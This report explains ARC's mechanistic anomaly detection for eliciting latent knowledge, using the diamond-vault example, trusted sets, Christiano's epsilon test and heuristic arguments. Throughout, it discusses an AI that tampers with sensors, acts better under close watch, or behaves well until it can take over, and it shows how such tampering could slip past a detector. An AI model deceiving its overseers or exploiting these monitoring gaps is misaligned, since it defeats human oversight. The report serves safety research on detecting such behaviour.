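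Jenner guessed that ARC might use a tampering detector to help build a full solution. Developers might do this by using the detector's flags as training labels. If they treat a flag as tampering, either after investigating it or out of caution, they could penalise a reporter for answering that the diamond is safe, even if a human viewer would believe it. This would penalise the human simulator on the examples where ordinary labels reward it. But the reporter could learn to reproduce the detector's verdict on the diamond and still simulate a human on every other subject.

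Xu told Filan in 2023 that his strongest hope was for mechanistic anomaly detection to handle all of ELK, but he thought it would most likely achieve nothing. If it worked only on the same range of situations as in training, he expected the resulting form of ELK to be "not that useful".

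## Choosing what to watch and collecting trusted examples

A detector compares one computation across many inputs, so its builder must first choose that computation, the function f. In the vault example, f outputs whether the forecast shows a diamond, but its starting point can vary.

### Where the computation starts

Xu described the vault's AI to Filan as a chain of three parts. A policy (a model that chooses actions) proposes a plan, the predictor forecasts what the camera will show as a result, and a picture-checker decides whether the forecast shows a diamond. Xu first proposed watching the whole chain.

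Filan objected with a story in which a devil tells the AI that it can keep the diamond safe only by beating him at chess. The AI has never had to think about chess, so its policy has to plan in a way that occurs nowhere in the trusted set. A detector that covers the policy could reasonably flag the plan, even though winning the game would protect the diamond. Any other plan that requires new thinking would have the same problem.

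Xu had two replies. The first was that planning a chess game might use the same mechanism as earlier planning, but he called this hope "kind of iffy" because he didn't really know what he meant by a mechanism. His second reply was to leave the policy out. The builder gives the finished plan to the predictor as an input and watches only the predictor and the checker. How the AI thought of the plan then doesn't matter, as long as the plan puts a diamond on camera for the normal reason.

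The shorter chain does not completely solve the problem of the devil. If the AI used to protect the diamond by building walls and now protects it by winning at chess, something new is happening in the world as well as in the policy, and the predictor has to represent it. Xu agreed that this was probably a different mechanism too.

Leaving the policy out also has a drawback, because the policy may have learned things that the predictor has not. Suppose only the policy has learned that a certain radio signal freezes the camera's picture. The policy sends the signal and lets the thief in. The predictor forecasts in its usual way that the diamond will appear on camera, and the detector finds nothing wrong because it doesn't monitor the policy. Leaving the policy out is therefore safe only if the predictor has learned at least as much about the effects of a plan as the policy has.

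Filan thought this meant the builder must either find the part of a trained network that evaluates plans, which may be as hard as finding mechanisms in the first place, or build the system in separate parts from the start. Xu wanted neither, and said that the outside predictor need not be the one the policy uses, as long as it is equally good. On how anyone would know that, he said, "I don't know, something, something, ELK", and added that he did not find this particular hope very plausible. He also noted that the simplest version assumes a benign predictor, one that is not itself trying to fool anybody, and that this is unrealistic in a variety of cases.

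The original SmartVault has less of this problem because it finds plans by search and has no separate policy with its own knowledge. The search may still find a plan whose effects the predictor gets wrong, but in that case no part of the system contained knowledge of the tampering.

Researchers can also avoid the question by supplying the plans themselves. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the vault as short Python programs. A protector and a robber act on a list that initially contains a diamond object, and a language model predicts three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed vault includes the word "Diamond". The model receives the protector's actions as part of its input, so the computation under study includes a predictor but no policy.

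Whichever chain the builder chooses, f should cover predictions, not the sensor readings that come in afterwards. Filan remarked that it would be odd to look for anomalies in the readings after the AI had killed everyone. Xu replied that he wants to monitor the prediction the AI relies on while it is still choosing what to do.

### Finding examples to trust

An example needs more than a safe-looking picture to belong in the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their detector, which needs samples whose underlying mechanisms people trust, as well as their outputs. Such samples may be hard to obtain. Xu assumes that a clean set exists, and he told Filan that how anyone would know it was clean is a complicated question.

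There are several ways to get one, and each depends on assumptions of its own:

- People can monitor a small number of cases much more closely than they could afford to do routinely. The owner of an AI-run company, for example, might follow everything the company does for a month instead of relying on an audit at the end. This assumes that closer monitoring would reveal tampering, and that the system does not behave better when it is under close watch.
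- People can use plans that they devised themselves or understand in full. Roger and colleagues define their trusted set this way, as cases where overseers can rule out tampering because they understand the actions and their effects. This assumes that their understanding is correct.
- People can collect examples early in training. Roger and colleagues describe an AI that first learns to imitate human demonstrations and only later goes through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to obtain higher rewards. They expect people to understand what the AI is doing until the second stage begins. This assumes that the demonstrations were honest and that the model really does imitate them.
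- People can use a policy that is too weak to tamper. Xu suggests one whose weights still have their random starting values. Its actions have no coherence, so it could not have hacked every sensor. This assumes that nobody else tampered with them, such as a robber.

Xu would then compare the random policy with a more capable one and test whether the diamond appears for the same reason under both. But the random policy can neither hack a camera nor build a wall, so its diamonds will survive mostly because nobody tried to steal them. A detector trained only on these examples may flag any active defence.

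The other methods have a milder version of the same weakness. Adding more varied cases to the trusted set brings in more legitimate mechanisms, which should reduce false alarms, but it also brings in cases that are harder to check. So in practice the trusted set will tend to hold simple cases, even though the detector will have to work on complicated ones.

Roger and colleagues built this gap into their vault programs. They wrote 29 easy templates for actions and 76 hard ones, choosing the easy ones so that at least one measurement is negative whenever the diamond is gone. The training data has 5,000 trusted programs, which use only easy templates, and 20,000 untrusted programs, which mix easy and hard ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

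In another of their datasets, the task is to judge whether a program is correct, and the trusted set consists of functions of four lines or fewer. Some short functions were wrong but passed some of their tests. Roger and colleagues removed these from the dataset, which they could do because they had a separate source of correct answers. An overseer without one would have had to find the misleading functions by inspection or leave them in.

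The choice of f affects how long a trusted set remains useful. If f begins with the predictor, each example is a plan whose outcome people have already checked, and they can run the same plan through a retrained predictor. If f includes the policy, a retrained policy may respond to the same situation with a different plan, whose outcome nobody has checked.

### Why the trusted set needs a bound on tampering

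In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano explains why a trusted set with no tampering in it would not be enough, even if people could collect one. Tampering may still have some probability under the distribution the examples came from, even though it happens in none of them. The best explanation of the model's behaviour on that distribution would then include tampering as one mechanism among many, and a detector that approved everything in the explanation would approve tampering too.

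So the builder needs an upper limit on how much of the good-looking behaviour could come from bad mechanisms. Christiano calls a limit of this kind ε and uses it in his formal test to decide which mechanisms an explanation may leave out.

Inspecting a random sample can put a rough upper limit on the rate of tampering, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. If people check 10,000 randomly chosen examples and find no tampering, they have good evidence that the rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000, because at that rate they would have only about a 5% chance of finding none. This limit covers only tampering that the inspectors would have recognised. A trick that fools them every time could be common in the sample without affecting the result, so the grounds for trust have to come from somewhere other than the sensors. Some contamination may be tolerable in practice, and Keenan and colleagues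 have tested their detector with small amounts of it.

### Flagging everything new

Once the builder has f and a trusted set, they have to decide what to do about mechanisms that are new but possibly harmless. Xu divides mechanistic anomaly detection into two problems. In the in-distribution problem, new cases keep coming from the same distribution as the trusted ones, and the danger is that the AI does something terrible on very rare occasions. In the out-of-distribution problem, the world changes and the AI has to respond in new ways. Filan pointed out that rare new things happen within a fixed distribution too, and Xu conceded that his names might not be accurate. For Xu, the main question is whether it is practical to flag every new thing.

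If they can, they list all the mechanisms at work on the trusted set and flag any output that arises in another way. Then they inspect the flagged case carefully. If it is harmless, they add its mechanism to the approved list, and if it is harmful, they retrain the AI to avoid it. Xu thinks this suits a world that does not change too fast, where the AI can do its job without novel actions that people don't really understand, and where people have time to decide. A builder can also keep harmful examples. Keenan and colleagues suggest scoring new cases partly on their resemblance to known anomalies.

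Xu argues that a large trusted set would keep false alarms rare. If the AI never misbehaved in a million clean samples, it can't misbehave at a rate much higher than one in a million, or people would probably have seen it. He reasons similarly that any harmless mechanism more common than that would already have appeared in the samples and joined the approved list, so false alarms should also occur around once in a million samples.

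This reasoning works for any single mechanism, but the false-alarm rate depends on all the unseen mechanisms together, and a great many rare ones can add up. A standard statistical tool, the Good-Turing estimate, gives the total:

probability that the next case uses an unseen mechanism ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of samples and N₁ is the number of mechanisms that occurred exactly once among them. This works because we can take out any one sample and treat it as the new case. Its mechanism is missing from the remaining samples only if it occurred once, which is true of N₁ of the N samples.

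The following figures are this report's calculation, not Xu's. If 10,000 mechanisms each occurred once in a million samples, an estimated 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 1%, of new cases would use an unseen mechanism, and the detector would flag them. That is 10,000 times Xu's rate, which would be right only if about one mechanism had occurred exactly once in the million samples.

Collecting more samples and retraining can lower the rate, as Xu expects, but it may take many samples. Suppose 1% of all cases are spread evenly over a million rare but harmless mechanisms, so that each mechanism accounts for one case in 100 million.

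| Trusted samples | Share of new cases that use an unseen mechanism |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.99% |
| 10 million | 0.90% |
| 100 million | 0.37% |
| 1 billion | Less than 0.0001% |

The first tenfold increase in data hardly helps, because most of the rare mechanisms still have not appeared. In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano gives a related example in which a billion equally important kinds of object permanence keep the diamond on camera. If ε is one in a billion, his test cannot tell any one of them from tampering. He regards such failures as mild and manageable. The builder could make ε smaller, or ask the AI for plans that succeed for about the same mix of reasons as before.

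The realistic row of the table depends on how finely people divide mechanisms. Xu notes that the world is so varied that every input could count as new, yet models handle this by applying forms of reasoning that work across many cases. If mechanisms are that broad, few will occur only once, and his estimate may be nearly right. But Filan worried that a description of reasoning general enough to cover both chess and the AI's earlier planning might also cover "behave well until you can take over". Nobody can say how many mechanisms there are without an agreed definition of one. Once a builder has adopted a definition, though, they could estimate the false-alarm rate before the system goes into use by counting the mechanisms that occur only once in the trusted set.

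None of these estimates holds if the distribution changes. Xu gives the example of a model that is trained only on dates before 2023 and then run in 2024. A detector that flags anything that was constant in training but is different now could flag every case that includes the date.

A million samples are also no evidence that misbehaviour is rarer than about one in a million. In a later research update, ARC describes a stricter approach that never assumes a model's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. For instance, low error on 100 random inputs would be no reason to expect low error on average. Training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised nature in that way, so people may still use samples to learn about the world. An approved list is partly compatible with this approach, since the detector checks each new case instead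 of presuming that it is normal, but the prediction that false alarms will be rare does rely on samples.

Whether flagging everything new is acceptable also depends on the purpose. Christiano considers it absolutely necessary for ELK to work outside the original distribution. For a model that might turn against its operators, he thinks it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and have people oversee them.

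### Adding a sixth camera

The vault's owner may want better sensors even if the vault and its robbers stay the same. In Xu's example, the owner uses the original five cameras to certify the trusted examples needed to bring a sixth into use. Xu told Filan that this should work, although he had not thought it through and considered it outside the scope of the current research.

Replacing cameras one at a time lets people use the others to check the new examples. If they replace all of them at once, they may no longer understand how their cameras work, and then they have no independent way to check the examples.

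Examples with tampering that none of the five original cameras revealed can also carry over into the six-camera set as trusted, and such errors could accumulate over many upgrades. But the sixth camera may expose some of them. If five cameras show a diamond and the sixth shows an empty pedestal, people have a reason to re-examine examples they had already accepted.

Sensors can also improve without anyone installing new equipment. Filan imagined an AI that keeps the people who watch the cameras healthy, or makes them better at noticing small problems. Almost anything good that an AI does might improve a sensor, and he wondered whether a detector would flag it. Xu again suggested going slowly, verifying after each change that people are still alive and well, and retraining on the new situation. But when the watchers gradually become more alert, there is no single event, like the installation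 of a sixth camera, after which people know to update their trusted set with new examples.

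## Deciding whether an output has the normal reason

Once the builder has chosen f and collected a trusted set, they need a rule for deciding when two outputs have the same reason. The answer depends on how much detail they use to describe the computation. "The weights and the input led to this forecast" is true of every forecast the predictor makes, so a detector that relied on it would never raise an alarm. A complete list of the activations on one input also explains the forecast, but almost no other input produces the same list, so a detector that compared lists would flag nearly everything.

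### Too coarse or too fine

Suppose an AI interferes with two sensors so that both register a diamond. Filan raised with Xu a coarse explanation of both readings, that the AI was trying to make a diamond appear and is good at what it tries to do. The same explanation would fit an AI that honestly protected the diamond. Xu agreed that it has some force and called this part of the subject confusing, but he wanted mechanisms to be more detailed. An aim does not guarantee that a particular action will achieve it, so the explanation has to cover how the action works, which here means how the AI interferes with each sensor.

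An explanation can leave out detail and still be right. Filan gave the example of a ball rolling down a ramp. If the ball is a point and friction is negligible, its speed at the bottom depends only on the height of the drop, because the energy it loses in height becomes energy of motion. This explanation holds for a straight ramp and for one with loops, but not if somebody places the ball at the bottom and pushes it to exactly the same speed. A tampering detector likewise has to cover many different paths and still exclude imitations.

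Nobody has a general method for finding the right level of description. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the builder of a detector must be confident about what counts as an individual mechanism, but may not need a deep description of what it does. Xu doubts that any one mechanism is distinct from all the others. He expects a "layered mess" of mechanisms that split and interact, which makes it hard to count the mechanisms in a program.

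### Christiano's test

In an appendix to the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano proposes a test that does not require anyone to say which mechanisms are bad. It has four steps:

1. Find an explanation, π, for why the model often predicts a safe-looking diamond on the trusted distribution. It will usually contain many mechanisms, possibly including tampering.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of this behaviour that comes from tampering and other bad mechanisms.
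3. Consider the sub-explanations of π, which keep some of its mechanisms and leave out others. Call a sub-explanation "plausibly good" if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set.
4. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond on a new input, work out how much of that prediction each plausibly good sub-explanation explains. The lowest figure is the input's score, and a low score means that the diamond may appear safe for an abnormal reason.

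The test uses the lowest figure because the builder does not know which mechanisms are bad, only that together they account for less than ε. If someone removed exactly the bad mechanisms, the remaining sub-explanation would still explain more than 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour. It is therefore among the plausibly good ones, even though nobody can pick it out, and the minimum cannot be higher than its figure:

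score(x\*) ≤ share of the prediction on x\* that good mechanisms explain.

If tampering alone produces the prediction, the right-hand side is 0, and so is the score. The same happens if the prediction comes from a mechanism that π does not contain, since no part of π can explain it. This guarantee holds only if ε is above the true share of bad mechanisms and π keeps good and bad mechanisms separate. Harmless mechanisms can get low scores too, so a low score does not show that a mechanism is bad.

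Xu described the same test with a figure of 99.9%, which corresponds to an ε of 0.001. He would look for an argument that explains 99.9% of the variance in the model's behaviour during training but does not explain its behaviour on the new input. If he found such an argument, he would be suspicious of the input.

### A worked example

The simplest case has N separate mechanisms, only one of which operates at a time, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. A set S of mechanisms is then plausibly good if

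sum of p_k for the mechanisms in S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

This case makes the test easy to understand, though Christiano does not expect real explanations to divide so neatly. Suppose five mechanisms account for all the safe-looking diamonds in a trusted distribution and ε is 0.001. A plausibly good set must then explain at least 0.999 of the behaviour.

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share | Share explained without it | Can the test leave it out? | Result for a new case |
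|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.70 | 0.30 | No | Passes |
| The lock holds | 0.25 | 0.75 | No | Passes |
| An alarm drives the thief away | 0.0491 | 0.9509 | No | Passes |
| The thief's drill breaks | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | Yes | Flagged, wrongly |
| A screen covers the camera | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | Yes | Flagged, rightly |

When a screen produces a new forecast, the sub-explanation without the screen explains none of it, so the score is 0. When the alarm produces the forecast, every plausibly good sub-explanation includes the alarm and explains the forecast in full, so the score is 1. The broken drill is harmless, but it gets the same score as the screen because the builder could leave it out with just as little loss. On this distribution the detector would flag 9 cases in 10,000, and 5 of those would be tampering.

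With separate mechanisms, the test flags any mechanism whose share is no larger than ε. Any ε high enough to flag the screen also flags the broken drill, which is even rarer. If the builder lowered ε to 0.00045, the test would miss the tampering with the screen but still flag the drill accident. If they raised ε to 0.05 to be safe, the test would also flag the alarm, and it would flag 5% of all cases. A builder who underestimates the share of tampering can miss thefts, while overestimating it leads to false alarms.

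When f is a number, as in Xu's version, the shares are shares of variance (the average squared distance from the mean), so the size of an effect matters as well as its frequency. The earlier score is made up of g, which depends on ordinary matters such as locks, and h, which responds to a screen. Suppose g has a variance of 4, and a screen appears in one case in 10,000. If the screen adds 4 to the score, h contributes about 0.04% of the variance, and the test can leave h out when ε is 0.001. If the screen adds 40, h contributes nearly 4%, so the test has to keep h and would pass the tampering. For this version, the builder therefore has to limit how far tampering can move the score, as well as how often it happens.

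Christiano's case of a billion kinds of object permanence, with ε at one in a billion, is more extreme. Applied strictly, the test would give every ordinary forecast a score of 0, because each forecast depends on a single kind of object permanence that the test can leave out.

One of Christiano's remedies is to make ε slightly smaller, which would stop these false alarms but is safe only if tampering is rarer still. His alternative is to ask the AI for many plans with the usual mix of reasons, so that the builder can judge them together. If 1,000 plans rely on 1,000 different kinds of object permanence, leaving out one kind loses only a thousandth of the total effect, whereas if all 1,000 rely on tampering, leaving it out loses the whole effect. This helps when a system can offer many plans, but not when there is only a single unusual plan to judge.

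### What a sub-explanation may leave out

The test assumes that the builder can leave out a mechanism only as a whole, and Christiano writes that it depends crucially on this. Choosing a sub-explanation should be like picking terms from a sum, rather than training a classifier that can accept or reject individual cases arbitrarily.

If the builder allowed exceptions for individual cases, such as "the usual explanation applies, except on input x\*", the detector would flag every new input. Because x\* is not in the trusted set, a sub-explanation with this exception does as well on that set as one without it, so it counts as plausibly good. But it explains none of the forecast on x\*, which brings the minimum down to 0. The builder could write the same kind of exception for any other new input.

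Christiano describes the opposite problem, writing that cherry-picking would always let someone find a plausibly good reason that does explain the instance. That is also true, but it would matter only if the test used the highest figure, in which case the detector would pass everything. Since the test uses the lowest figure, the problem comes from reasons that fail to explain the instance, and Christiano's wording looks like a slip.

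His replies to comments on the Alignment Research Center post mostly support this reading. He told Kumar that one plausibly good sub-explanation that fails on the new input is enough for a flag. In a reply to Charlie Steiner, though, he describes searching for a sub-explanation that covers the training behaviour but not the new input, then calls the behaviour potentially anomalous if you can't find one. But under the test, finding one is the reason to flag. Allowing unlimited exceptions would make either version of the test useless.

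The builder cannot drop a term from the sum for one forecast and keep it for the others. Leaving out "the lock holds" removes it for the quarter of trusted forecasts that depend on the lock. Leaving a new forecast unexplained therefore also leaves unexplained the trusted forecasts that arise in the same way. The share of trusted forecasts affected lets the test distinguish a familiar mechanism from a rare one without anyone knowing what either represents.

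The condition does not specify how large the terms should be, so the problem of coarse and fine descriptions returns. If π combines "nobody tries to steal it" and "a screen covers the camera" into a single term, "whatever is in front of the lens looks like an undisturbed diamond", that term has a share of 0.7005. The test cannot leave it out, so the screen passes. If π instead divides "nobody tries to steal it" into 1,000 equal versions according to the weather and the time of day, each has a share of 0.0007. The test can then leave out any one of them, so it flags 70% of all cases even though nothing about the vault has changed.

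Christiano lists limiting the number of sub-explanations as a problem that may or may not be solvable. In the same comment, he refers to every "small" heuristic argument that explains the training behaviour. A size limit would rule out long lists of exceptions, but a single exception for the input in question may be short enough to fit within it.

Christiano describes finding the explanation and the sub-explanation as problems in NP, which means that anyone can check a proposed answer efficiently, even if it was hard to find. A flag therefore comes with evidence that people can check, namely a sub-explanation that covers the trusted set but not the new input. A pass has no comparable evidence, because the search may have missed such a sub-explanation.

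### Circuits and causal scrubbing

The test still needs a definition of "explains". Christiano's 2022 post names heuristic arguments and causal scrubbing as candidates. A simpler candidate is a circuit found automatically. Which outputs count as having the same reason depends on the definition.

A made-up network shows how an output can look normal without having the normal reason. Its diamond score is the product of two internal quantities, u and v, and the builder counts any score near 1 as a safe-looking diamond. On the trusted set, u and v are always within 0.01 of 1. On a new input, tampering sets both to −1, so the score is (−1) × (−1) = 1.

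A circuit is a part of a network that is sufficient to reproduce some behaviour. On this definition, two outputs have the same reason if the same parts are enough to produce them. A program can search for a circuit by deleting parts of the network for as long as the rest still reproduces the behaviour on the trusted set, and nobody has to interpret what remains. In the small network with units a, b and c, this search would keep only a, so the detector would flag the screen.

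That definition is too coarse for the network that multiplies u and v. The search has to keep u, v and the multiplication, because deleting either quantity would ruin the score on the trusted set. The circuit therefore reproduces the tampered score exactly, so the detector raises no alarm. The definition can also be too fine. Suppose two units are both on whenever the diamond is safe, and either is enough to produce the picture. The search can delete one of them without lowering the score on the trusted set. If a new, harmless input turns on only the deleted unit, the detector flags it, even though that unit was active throughout the trusted set.

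Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about which internal quantities matter for a behaviour. The researcher replaces the quantities that supposedly do not matter with values recorded on other inputs, then measures how much of the behaviour survives. To adapt this to Christiano's test, the builder could take the replacement values from the trusted set. Two outputs would then have the same reason if both survive the same replacements.

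In the example, replacing u alone makes almost no difference on the trusted set, where u is always close to 1. On the tampered input, it changes the score from 1 to about −1, so the detector flags the tampering that the circuit missed. But replacing both u and v brings the score back to about 1 and hides the tampering. Because Christiano's test takes the minimum over all permitted sub-explanations, one replacement that exposes the tampering is enough, provided the builder permits it. Causal scrubbing measures how well a hypothesis holds up but does not supply the hypotheses to try, which determine what the detector can distinguish.

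### Heuristic arguments

ARC's preferred candidate is the heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity from a system's structure and, unlike a proof, remains open to revision. Xu explained the idea with products. Someone who knows only the averages of A and B can estimate the average of their product by presuming that A and B are independent, which gives E[A] × E[B]. If someone else then points out that the two are correlated, the estimate becomes

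E[AB] = E[A] × E[B] + Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much A and B vary together. A heuristic estimator is a procedure that turns a list of such considerations into an estimate. For a neural network, it could start with the average of each input and carry the averages forward through every operation, presuming independence throughout. This soon produces errors. If a quantity has an average of 0, the procedure estimates that its square also has an average of 0, although the true average is positive whenever the quantity varies. A better argument adds the variances and covariances that matter, then more complicated relationships where necessary.

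These additions can serve as the terms that a sub-explanation keeps or leaves out. For the product of u and v, both of which have an average of about 1 on the trusted set,

uv = 1 + (u − 1) + (v − 1) + (u − 1)(v − 1).

Averaged over the trusted set, the last term is the covariance of u and v. It is never larger than 0.0001 there, because u and v stay within 0.01 of 1, so omitting it makes almost no difference. On the tampered input, the four terms are 1, −2, −2 and 4. Without the last term, the estimate is −3, far from the actual score of 1, so the detector flags the input. Two outputs now have the same reason if the same averages and joint variations account for both.

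This definition agrees with Xu about the model that adds unusually large numbers, because a sum has no joint term to leave out. A product does have one. If a model has only multiplied numbers near 1 and now has to calculate 3 × 3, the estimate without the joint term is 5 instead of 9. The detector would treat part of the answer as anomalous, even though the model used its usual algorithm.

Covariances also let a heuristic argument represent a hidden common cause. In an example from Xu, a camera and a scale each register a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If they were independent, both would register one in a quarter of cases, but both do in half. The difference of a quarter is their covariance, which arises because a real diamond affects both.

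Two simultaneous faults could have the same effect. If each sensor gives a false reading once in 1,000 cases, independently of the other, both do so about once in a million. A sub-explanation can therefore leave out the possibility of simultaneous faults and still explain all but about a millionth of the behaviour on the trusted set. If someone manipulates both sensors at once, this sub-explanation fails completely and the detector flags the case. Christiano adds a condition for pairs of sensors, meant to keep the test from also flagging new ways of protecting the diamond.

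The sub-explanation in this example describes an impossible situation, in which the camera registers a diamond and the scale registers a diamond but the two do not both register one. Xu accepts this because the test must be able to leave out the link between two faults while keeping the faults themselves. This is one of his reasons for rejecting the more familiar approach of choosing the most uncertain probability distribution that fits the known facts, since a distribution over real states of the network cannot include an impossible one. A definition of "explains" for this purpose must therefore apply even to descriptions that contradict themselves.

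Some explanations are too coarse to count as heuristic arguments. Christiano told Kumar that it isn't enough to assert that the predictor works, and that the argument has to trace which activations are correlated, in what ways, and why this leads to human-like predictions. ARC also wants these arguments to contain no measured parts, whereas Xu says approaches related to causal scrubbing often involve measuring some things and deducing the rest. Xu would still be content to call causal scrubbing a heuristic argument if it worked, and Christiano expects the two approaches to run into similar difficulties.

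One difficulty is selective evidence. Xu considers a long sum whose terms are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, each with a plus or minus sign that is effectively random. If none of the signs are known, the natural estimate is 0. Suppose the first four are plus, minus, minus and plus. Reporting all four terms moves the estimate to about 0.70, but reporting only the positive ones moves it to about 1.06. To prevent this, Xu prefers to give the estimator everything examined in the search for an argument, including the discarded terms. But Christiano's test deliberately leaves things out, so a finished theory would have to allow that while preventing selective reporting.

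ARC has not finished such a theory. In 2023 Xu said that ARC had a fairly good formal statement of what an estimator should do for one restricted class of circuits, in which every operation squares its input, and that its existing estimators were deficient in various ways. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), heuristic arguments could apply even when a network's property has no compact explanation that people can understand. This makes them attractive for large models, provided that they can be found.

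*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests learning an explanation alongside the network, with both adjusted gradually by gradient descent. The explanation would consist of features, possibly simple functions of the network's weights and of other features. Training would select features that let an estimator correctly predict a high average reward. Individual features would be natural terms for the test to leave out of the explanation, but predicting the average accurately does not ensure that each feature corresponds to one mechanism. If one feature covered both the lock and the screen, the test could not separate them.

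The same gap remains in the stated aim of current research, which Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes as predicting properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does, with a certificate of accuracy. A method could achieve this without providing a way to divide a prediction into mechanisms. Keenan and colleagues avoid that division by using influence functions as a practical measure of whether two outputs share a mechanism. These functions estimate how far the two outputs depend on the same weights.

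## Allowing new solutions while catching tampering

Christiano's test flags any mechanism that contributed too little to the trusted set, whether or not it does harm. While the vault and its robbers stay the same, this causes a few false alarms, such as the broken drill. If circumstances change, the owner could lose the diamond, because the only plan that would save it may be new and the test would flag it.

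### Three routes to a safe-looking diamond

In the appendix to the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano draws a graph of causes in which each event happens if at least one of the events leading to it happens. It has three routes to a safe-looking diamond:

- Nobody tries to steal the diamond, so it stays in place and the sensors show it.
- Somebody tries to steal it and a clever defence stops them, so the sensors show a diamond that is still there.
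- Somebody steals it and tampers with the sensors, which go on showing it.

Suppose the trusted examples come from a year without any attempted thefts. "Nobody tried to steal it" then explains practically every safe-looking diamond in the set, so a sub-explanation containing nothing else counts as plausibly good. If a thief then arrives and the AI proposes to stop him with a new kind of wall, the sub-explanation accounts for none of the forecast that the diamond will look safe, so the plan scores 0. A plan to let the thief go and tamper with the sensors also scores 0. Christiano believes that his approach can probably distinguish a defence from tampering. But it may also distinguish a defence from an undisturbed vault, and the test gives defences and tampering the same low score because neither leaves the vault undisturbed.

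Adjusting ε does not help. In the earlier example, the alarm that drove thieves away passed the test because it accounted for nearly 5% of the trusted behaviour. A new defence accounts for none of that behaviour, so it falls below any ε the builder could choose. Christiano calls false alarms on familiar cases mild but considers false alarms on new defences much more severe. Xu told Filan that the owner would be stuck, because the AI has never built a wall or manipulated a sensor before and the detector would rule out both. Vaniver, who raised the case of the new cancer drug in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, thinks that wanting something done for an unusual reason is the typical important case.

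David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, set out his doubts about its plans after leaving, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) and two further posts. ARC recommends the series for understanding the objections. He imagines a thief who attacks with a swarm of nanobots, microscopic robots that never appeared in the trusted set. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the nanobots that have grabbed the diamond, which falls back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count this defense as the usual reason the diamond appears safe and still count sensor tampering as unusual.

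Matolcsi reported that the rest of ARC agreed that a detector built only from examples would raise false alarms in cases like this. They seemed to disagree about how unusual a case had to be to cause one. Matolcsi expected an alarm whenever the thief brought a slightly different drill, while his colleagues thought it would take something stranger. He was not sure the disagreement was meaningful, because nobody was close to having a working algorithm whose false alarms they could count. A member of ARC who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* listed false alarms among the biggest objections.

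Christiano gives three reasons why the approach is interesting despite this problem. First, a system barred from using new mechanisms can still outperform people. In many cases it could carry out plans that no human understands, as long as the mechanism that puts the diamond on camera stays the same. How much it could do depends on how the AI's reasoning is organised. Second, as mentioned earlier, human oversight of unfamiliar situations may be enough to guard against a model that might turn on its operators. Third, and most important in his view, there are plausible ways to solve the problem.

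In his reply to Vaniver, Christiano wrote that he had more confidence in the choice of research topic than in the strategy for new situations. He expected that nobody could say much about changed circumstances before solving the simpler case, in which circumstances stay the same. This is a reason to postpone the harder case, but postponing it only helps if the solution to the simpler case extends to it.

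### For the normal reason, for any reason

Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but to be in the vault "for any reason". The AI may therefore find a new way to keep the diamond in the vault. But when the AI forecasts a picture of the diamond, the detector should accept it only if the diamond's presence leads to the picture through the mechanism at work in the trusted set.

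The approach can therefore handle the case of a devil who wants to play chess for the diamond. Winning the game is a new way to keep the diamond in the vault, but the camera still shows the diamond for the usual reason, which is that it is there. If the diamond stands for human beings, the AI can protect them with a new kind of meteor shield or a sophisticated military campaign, as long as they look healthy on camera because they are healthy.

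We can't make this division by locating the diamond inside the predictor, because the approach avoids translating the predictor's concepts. A single sensor is not enough either, because nothing on the causal path to it shows that the path should be divided at the diamond.

A second sensor of a different kind adds a second causal path. Christiano puts a pressure plate under the diamond, and Xu uses a scale for the same purpose. If we trace the camera's reading and the scale's reading back through their causes, the two paths first meet at the diamond, whether nobody tried to steal it or a wall stopped the thief. If the thief doctored the camera and the scale, each reading has its own cause, and the paths do not meet at the diamond.

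ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the same idea to a much simpler world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across it. In Christiano's version, one sensor monitors the cell at (25, 25) and another the cell at (75, 75). A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 200 steps to go from one sensor to the other. In every training example where the second sensor registers a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed both.

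Two separate gliders could produce the same readings if their timing were right, and a detector should flag that case. But if an agent cleared debris from the path and sent a glider along it, the sensors would agree for the usual reason, so the detector should let this pass even though the method is new.

Xu sees a risk that the distinction between "for the normal reason" and "for any reason" makes no sense. He uses the two-sensor construction to try to show that the distinction is meaningful.

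### What the second sensor adds

In Xu's example of the camera and the scale, a diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so both sensors are on in 50% of cases, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

A correlation is a property of many cases, so it is not obvious what it means for two sensors to be correlated on a single new input. Xu therefore considers whether both sensors are on. A little algebra connects this to the correlation. Let c be 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it does not, and let s be the same for the scale. Then cs is 1 only when both are on, and

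cs = 1/4 + ½(c − ½) + ½(s − ½) + (c − ½)(s − ½).

Averaged over the trusted set, the last term is the covariance of the two sensors, which is 1/4. It is also 1/4 on a new input where both sensors are on. The detector can therefore check whether the mechanism that produces this 1/4 on the new input is the one that produced it in the trusted set.

The table adds the independent faults described earlier, which make each sensor register a missing diamond once in 1,000 cases. It gives the expected number of readings in a million trusted cases.

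| | Cases | Camera on | Scale on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Diamond absent | 500,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.5 |

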